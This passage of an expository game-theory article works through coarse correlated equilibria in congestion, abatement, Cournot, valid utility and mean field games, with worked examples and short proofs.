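People could produce the same result without a mediator. Over six nights, they could leave the bar empty on two and split into halves that take turns going on the other four. Each person's total cost would be 4, the same as if they went every night and 2 less than if they always stayed home. Nobody would have regret, even though the flow would not be an equilibrium on four of the six nights.

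The game has a potential, but the collapse proof fails at its first step because the potential isn't convex. In terms of costs, the potential is $y-2y^2$ plus a constant for $y$ up to 1/2, which is concave.

### Populations with different costs

Populations that differ only in how they value time cause no difficulty. Suppose population $k$ has a cost of $v_k$ times the travel time plus any toll. Dividing its costs by $v_k$ leaves its equilibrium conditions unchanged. Each population's cost is then travel time plus a constant for each road, and the potential is convex as long as travel times never fall with load.

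Koessler and colleagues point out that when congestion affects populations differently, the game may have no convex potential, so a correlated Wardrop equilibrium can be better than the only ordinary Wardrop equilibrium. Their 2023 version illustrates this with a coin toss that sends all or none of one population to road $b$. That scheme isn't an equilibrium, because people sent to road $b$ have a cost of 2 there and would have a cost of 1 on road $a$. However, another example shows that the conclusion is correct.

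Two populations, each of size 1, choose between roads 1 and 2, and no cost falls with load. Population 1's cost is always 2 on road 1, and population 2's cost is always 2 on road 2. Population 1's cost on road 2 and population 2's cost on road 1 are both 0 at loads up to 3/4, rise linearly to 3 at a load of 1, and stay at 3 at higher loads.

In the only Wardrop equilibrium, each population uses only its own road and has a cost of 2. Population 1 would use road 2 only if the load there were at most 11/12. Road 1 would then have a load above 1, so population 2 would have a cost of 3 on road 1 and 2 on road 2. All of population 2 would therefore use road 2, giving it a load of at least 1, which contradicts the bound of 11/12. By the same reasoning, population 2 does not use road 1.

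A mediator can do better by choosing one of three patterns with equal probability:

| Population 1 | Population 2 | Loads on roads 1, 2 | Average cost to populations 1, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all on road 1 | all on road 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 1/4 on road 1, 3/4 on road 2 | all on road 1 | 1.25, 0.75 | 0.5, 3 |
| all on road 2 | 3/4 on road 1, 1/4 on road 2 | 0.75, 1.25 | 3, 0.5 |

Each population's average cost is 11/6, about 8 per cent less than at the Wardrop equilibrium. When the mediator sends members of population 1 to road 2, their average cost is 12/7, which is less than 2. When it sends them to road 1, the alternative would have an average cost of 2.4. The same holds for population 2 with the roads exchanged. The game has no potential because the two populations affect each other unequally. On road 1, traffic from population 1 can slow population 2, but not the reverse.

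Uncertainty can prevent the collapse even without congestion, as in the earlier example with accidents on road A. If the mediator sends everyone to A on all clear days and on a share $\alpha$ of accident days, a driver sent to A has an expected cost of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Road B always costs 1/3, so drivers obey as long as $\alpha$ is at most 1/2. The average cost is $(1+2\alpha)/6$, which rises from 1/6 at $\alpha=0$ to 1/3 at $\alpha=1/2$, at which point the mediator's information no longer helps drivers.

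### A few players who choose amounts

Countries that decide how much pollution to cut, or firms that decide how much to produce, choose from a continuous range. Neyman (1997) proved in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games* that in any such game with bounded payoffs, convex sets of choices and a smooth concave potential, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of joint choices that maximise the potential. If the potential is strictly concave and the sets of choices are also compact, there is only one correlated equilibrium.

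The argument shows what a coarse deviation lacks. Let $P$ be the potential, $q$ the mediator's random draw of everyone's amounts and $z$ a joint choice that maximises $P$. In a correlated equilibrium, player $i$ can't gain by moving the recommended amount $q_i$ slightly towards $z_i$. A player's payoff and the potential change at the same rate when that player moves, so

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\frac{\partial P}{\partial q_i}(q)\,(z_i-q_i)\Bigr]\le0.$$

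Adding this up over the players and using concavity gives $P(z)\le\mathbb E[P(q)]$. The mediator must therefore always draw a maximiser.

The deviation "slightly less than whatever I'm told" depends on the recommendation. The coarse condition covers only fixed amounts, and Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Coarse Correlated Equilibria in an Abatement Game*, showed that this leaves room for improvement. Two countries choose how much to cut emissions, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Both benefit from the total, with diminishing returns, and each pays for its own cuts:

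$$u_i=(q_1+q_2)-2(q_1+q_2)^2-q_i^2.$$

At the Nash equilibrium, each country cuts 0.1 and receives a payoff of 0.11. At the optimum, each cuts 1/9 and receives about 0.1111. The mediator tosses a coin to decide which country cuts $(11+\sqrt3)/104$, about 0.122, and which cuts $(11-\sqrt3)/104$, about 0.089. Each country then receives an average payoff of 299/2704, or about 0.1106.

If a country opts out and always cuts an amount $q$, it averages

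$$\tfrac{15}{26}q-3q^2+\tfrac{11}{104}-\tfrac{31}{1352}.$$

The best fixed amount is $q=5/52$, about 0.096, which gives exactly 299/2704, the same as obeying, so no fixed amount does better. But a country that learns it has to cut 0.122 knows that the other will cut only 0.089, and its best response is about 0.107. The scheme therefore works only if both countries commit before the coin lands.

Both countries stick to the coin toss because total cuts never vary while both take part. With general coefficients, let country $i$'s payoff be $a(q_1+q_2)-b(q_1+q_2)^2-cq_i^2$, and let $v$ be the variance of each country's cuts under the coin toss. Varying its own cuts lowers a country's average payoff by $cv$. If it instead always cut the average amount, the total would vary with the other country's cuts, which would lower its average payoff by $bv$. Its average payoff is therefore $(b-c)v$ higher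 when it takes part, and the mediator can use that advantage to ask for deeper cuts.

This also suggests why the scheme fails when $c$ exceeds $b$, and a short calculation confirms that no other scheme works either. Write $d_i$ for the difference between country $i$'s cuts and its Nash amount. Applying the coarse condition to each country with the Nash amount as the fixed choice, and adding the results, gives

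$$\mathbb E\bigl[(b+c)(d_1^2+d_2^2)+4b\,d_1d_2\bigr]\le0.$$

Since $2d_1d_2$ is at least $-(d_1^2+d_2^2)$, the left side is at least $(c-b)\,\mathbb E[d_1^2+d_2^2]$. If $c>b$, both differences must be zero, and the Nash equilibrium is the only CCE.

The possible gain is small here, because the Nash equilibrium already achieves 99 per cent of the best total payoff. The coin toss recovers about half of the rest. A mediator who cares about emissions more than about the countries' payoffs can change much more. Dokka, Moulin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Abatement Levels and Welfare by Coarse Correlation in an Environmental Game*, found the CCE with the largest total cuts:

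| Outcome | Cuts by the two countries | Total cuts | Average payoff to each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| CCE with the highest payoffs | 0.122 and 0.089 | 0.212 | 0.1106 |
| Joint optimum | 0.111 and 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.1111 |
| CCE with the largest cuts | 0.306 and 0 | 0.306 | 0.072 |

In the last row, a coin toss determines which country makes all the cuts. Total cuts are 53 per cent above the Nash level and payoffs are about 35 per cent below it, yet neither country gains by opting out alone. If payoffs must not fall below the Nash level, cuts can increase by at most 11.5 per cent.

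That last figure shrinks as the number of countries grows. For $a=b=1$ and $c=0.78$, *Equilibrium Design by Coarse Correlation in Quadratic Games* (Dokka, Moulin and colleagues, 2020) reports an increase of about 8 per cent with three countries and less than 0.1 per cent with 100. Without the limit on payoffs, though, the gain persists. If $c$ is half of $b$, a mediator of 50 countries can raise total cuts by 35 per cent by picking one country at random to make all the cuts. The limit theorem for small players doesn't apply, because any of these countries can make all the cuts by itself.

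### When average play still reaches Nash

Whether no-regret players can end up with such a scheme depends on how they learn. Suppose each country adjusts its cuts by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that would have raised its latest payoff. The standard proof for gradient methods bounds

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial q_i}(q^t)\,(z_i-q_i^t)$$

by a constant times $\sqrt T$, for any fixed amount $z_i$ in a bounded range. This is the quantity in Neyman's argument, with rounds of play in place of the mediator's draws. The average potential therefore approaches its maximum, and play approaches the Nash equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The coin toss remains a possible outcome for other no-regret rules, such as those that follow a schedule.

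In what *On the convergence of regret minimization dynamics in concave games* (Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav, 2009) calls socially concave games, the players' average play converges to a Nash equilibrium when they all use any no-regret rules. A game is socially concave if some weighted sum of the payoffs, with positive weights $\lambda_i$, is concave in all players' choices, and each player's payoff is convex in the choices of the others.

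Let $\bar x$ be the average of everyone's choices over $T$ rounds, and let $z_i$ be player $i$'s best response to the others' average. Convexity in the others' choices means that always playing $z_i$ would have earned at least $u_i(z_i,\bar x_{-i})$ per round. Concavity of the weighted sum means that the players' actual payoffs, weighted and averaged, were at most $\sum_i\lambda_iu_i(\bar x)$. Combining these with the definition of regret,

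$$\sum_i\lambda_i\bigl[u_i(z_i,\bar x_{-i})-u_i(\bar x)\bigr]\le\frac1T\sum_i\lambda_iR_i(T).$$

Every bracket on the left is nonnegative, so if regret per round tends to zero, each bracket does too, and $\bar x$ approaches the set of Nash equilibria.

Even-Dar and colleagues showed that linear Cournot competition has this structure. Suppose two firms with no production costs sell the same good at a price of $1-q_1-q_2$. At the Nash equilibrium, each makes 1/3 and earns 1/9. If they instead alternate, with one making 1/2 while the other makes 1/6, the price stays at 1/3 and each still earns 1/9 on average. Neither firm has regret, because no fixed output would have earned it more. Their average outputs equal the equilibrium outputs, although they are never at equilibrium in any round. Choosing the most profitable response to the others' latest outputs is much less reliable. If four such firms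 start from equal outputs and all respond at once, their distance from equilibrium grows by half each round until some output hits a limit.

The abatement game isn't socially concave, because each country's payoff is concave rather than convex in the other's cuts. Congestion games in which a few hauliers split their traffic are socially concave if each road's cost is a straight-line function of its traffic. A haulier's total cost is then linear in the others' traffic, and the social cost is convex. If road costs curve upwards, a haulier's payoff may not be convex in the others' traffic. Chen and Lu allow such costs and note that the games they study are not socially concave.

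### Valid utility games

A guarantee on total payoffs needs its own smoothness inequality, and Vetta's valid utility games (2002) provide a standard one. Each player picks a subset of a set of elements, such as places to put a camera. The welfare $W(s)$ is the value $V$ of all the elements that anyone picks. $V$ is nonnegative and submodular, so an element adds no more value to a larger collection than to a smaller one inside it. Piliouras and colleagues list two conditions on payoffs: each player receives at least what they add to $W$, and the payoffs sum to at most $W$. One way to satisfy both is to give each player exactly what they add, which researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning call the Wonderful Life Utility.

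If $V$ also never falls when the collection grows, every CCE achieves at least half the best possible welfare. Let $s^*$ be a joint choice with the highest welfare, and suppose each player $i$ considers switching alone from $s_i$ to $s_i^*$.

1. The player would receive at least what $s_i^*$ adds to the other players' elements.
2. By submodularity, this is at least what $s_i^*$ adds to a larger collection, made up of everything in $s$ and the optimal choices of players $1$ to $i-1$.
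3. Adding these amounts over the players gives the value of everything in $s$ and $s^*$ together, minus $W(s)$. Since $V$ never falls, this is at least $W(s^*)-W(s)$.

With the coarse condition in the second step,

$$\mathbb E[W(s)]\ge\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_iu_i(s)\Bigr]\ge\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_iu_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\Bigr]\ge W(s^*)-\mathbb E[W(s)],$$

so $\mathbb E[W(s)]\ge\tfrac12W(s^*)$.

Two camera operators are enough to reach the limit. Each square they watch is worth 1, and each operator's payoff is the number of squares that only they watch. Operator 1 can watch the north square or the south square. Operator 2 can watch the north square or switch off. If operator 1 watches the north square and operator 2 is off, neither gains by changing alone, but they cover one square instead of the two they could cover.

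Piliouras and colleagues' definition omits the condition that $V$ never falls, and the bound fails without it. Suppose a weak transmitter is worth 0.01 alone, a strong one is worth 1 alone, and the two together are worth 0 because they interfere. If each owner receives what their transmitter adds, then having only the weak one on is an equilibrium. Welfare is then 1 per cent of the maximum, and would be lower still with a weaker transmitter.

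During learning, average welfare is at least half the maximum, minus a small error equal to half the sum of the players' regrets per round. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (2015) showed that for a class of optimistic learning rules, this error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds, because the sum of the players' total regrets stays bounded.

### Choosing the best equilibrium

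When the collapse fails, a mediator can choose among different equilibria. *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas, June 2026) studies how to make that choice in games that unfold over time. A mean field game has a continuum of similar players. Each player has a state, such as a position or a stock of pollution, that drifts according to the player's actions and is subject to random shocks. A player's cost depends on their own state and actions and on the distribution of states across the population.

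The mediator, whom Campi and colleagues call a moderator, draws a random path for the whole population at the start and recommends actions that fit it. Two conditions make this a CCE:

- If everyone obeys, the population follows the path that the moderator drew.
- Nobody can lower their expected cost by choosing a strategy in advance without seeing the draw. That strategy may still react to the player's own shocks.

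The moderator also has an objective, which may differ from the players'. A game with a single Nash equilibrium can have infinitely many coarse correlated equilibria (CCE), and some games have CCE but no Nash equilibrium.

To find the best equilibrium, Campi and colleagues describe behaviour by an occupation measure, which records how much time a player spends in each state taking each action, and where the player ends up. The laws of motion become linear equations in this measure. The moderator picks a probability distribution over occupation measures, and each possible deviation adds one linear inequality, as each fixed choice does in a finite game. Under their assumptions, the distributions that satisfy these conditions form a compact convex set. The moderator's objective is linear and continuous on this set, so a best equilibrium exists.

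Their learning method combines the moderator's objective and the players' regret in a single sum,

$$\text{moderator's cost}+\lambda\cdot\text{regret},$$

where $\lambda\ge0$ is a price on regret. It alternates between adjusting the distribution to reduce the sum and raising $\lambda$ when regret is positive or lowering it when regret is negative.

The El Farol bar shows how this works, with the average cost as the moderator's objective. At $\lambda=0$, the plan with the lowest average cost sends half the population every night. Its cost is 1/2, but going every night would cost 0, so regret is 1/2 and $\lambda$ rises. A night with half the population at the bar contributes $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\lambda$ to the sum, and an empty night contributes $1-\lambda$. These are equal at $\lambda=1/3$. Above 1/3, empty nights give the smaller sum, and regret falls. So $\lambda$ can settle only at 1/3, with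 empty nights a third of the time, where regret is zero. At $\lambda=1/3$ no attendance gives a sum below 2/3, which proves that no CCE of the bar game has an average cost below 2/3.

If the players' best deviation is always unique, then after $N$ rounds of the general method the averaged solution is within order $1/\sqrt N$ of the optimum, measured by the combined sum. The proof doesn't require the monotonicity condition used in many results on learning in mean field games. The exact method works with infinitely many variables, so Campi and colleagues approximate it with neural networks. They tested the approximation on a flocking model and on a version of the abatement game with a continuum of players. The moderator runs the calculation, so players need only decide whether to accept its recommendations.
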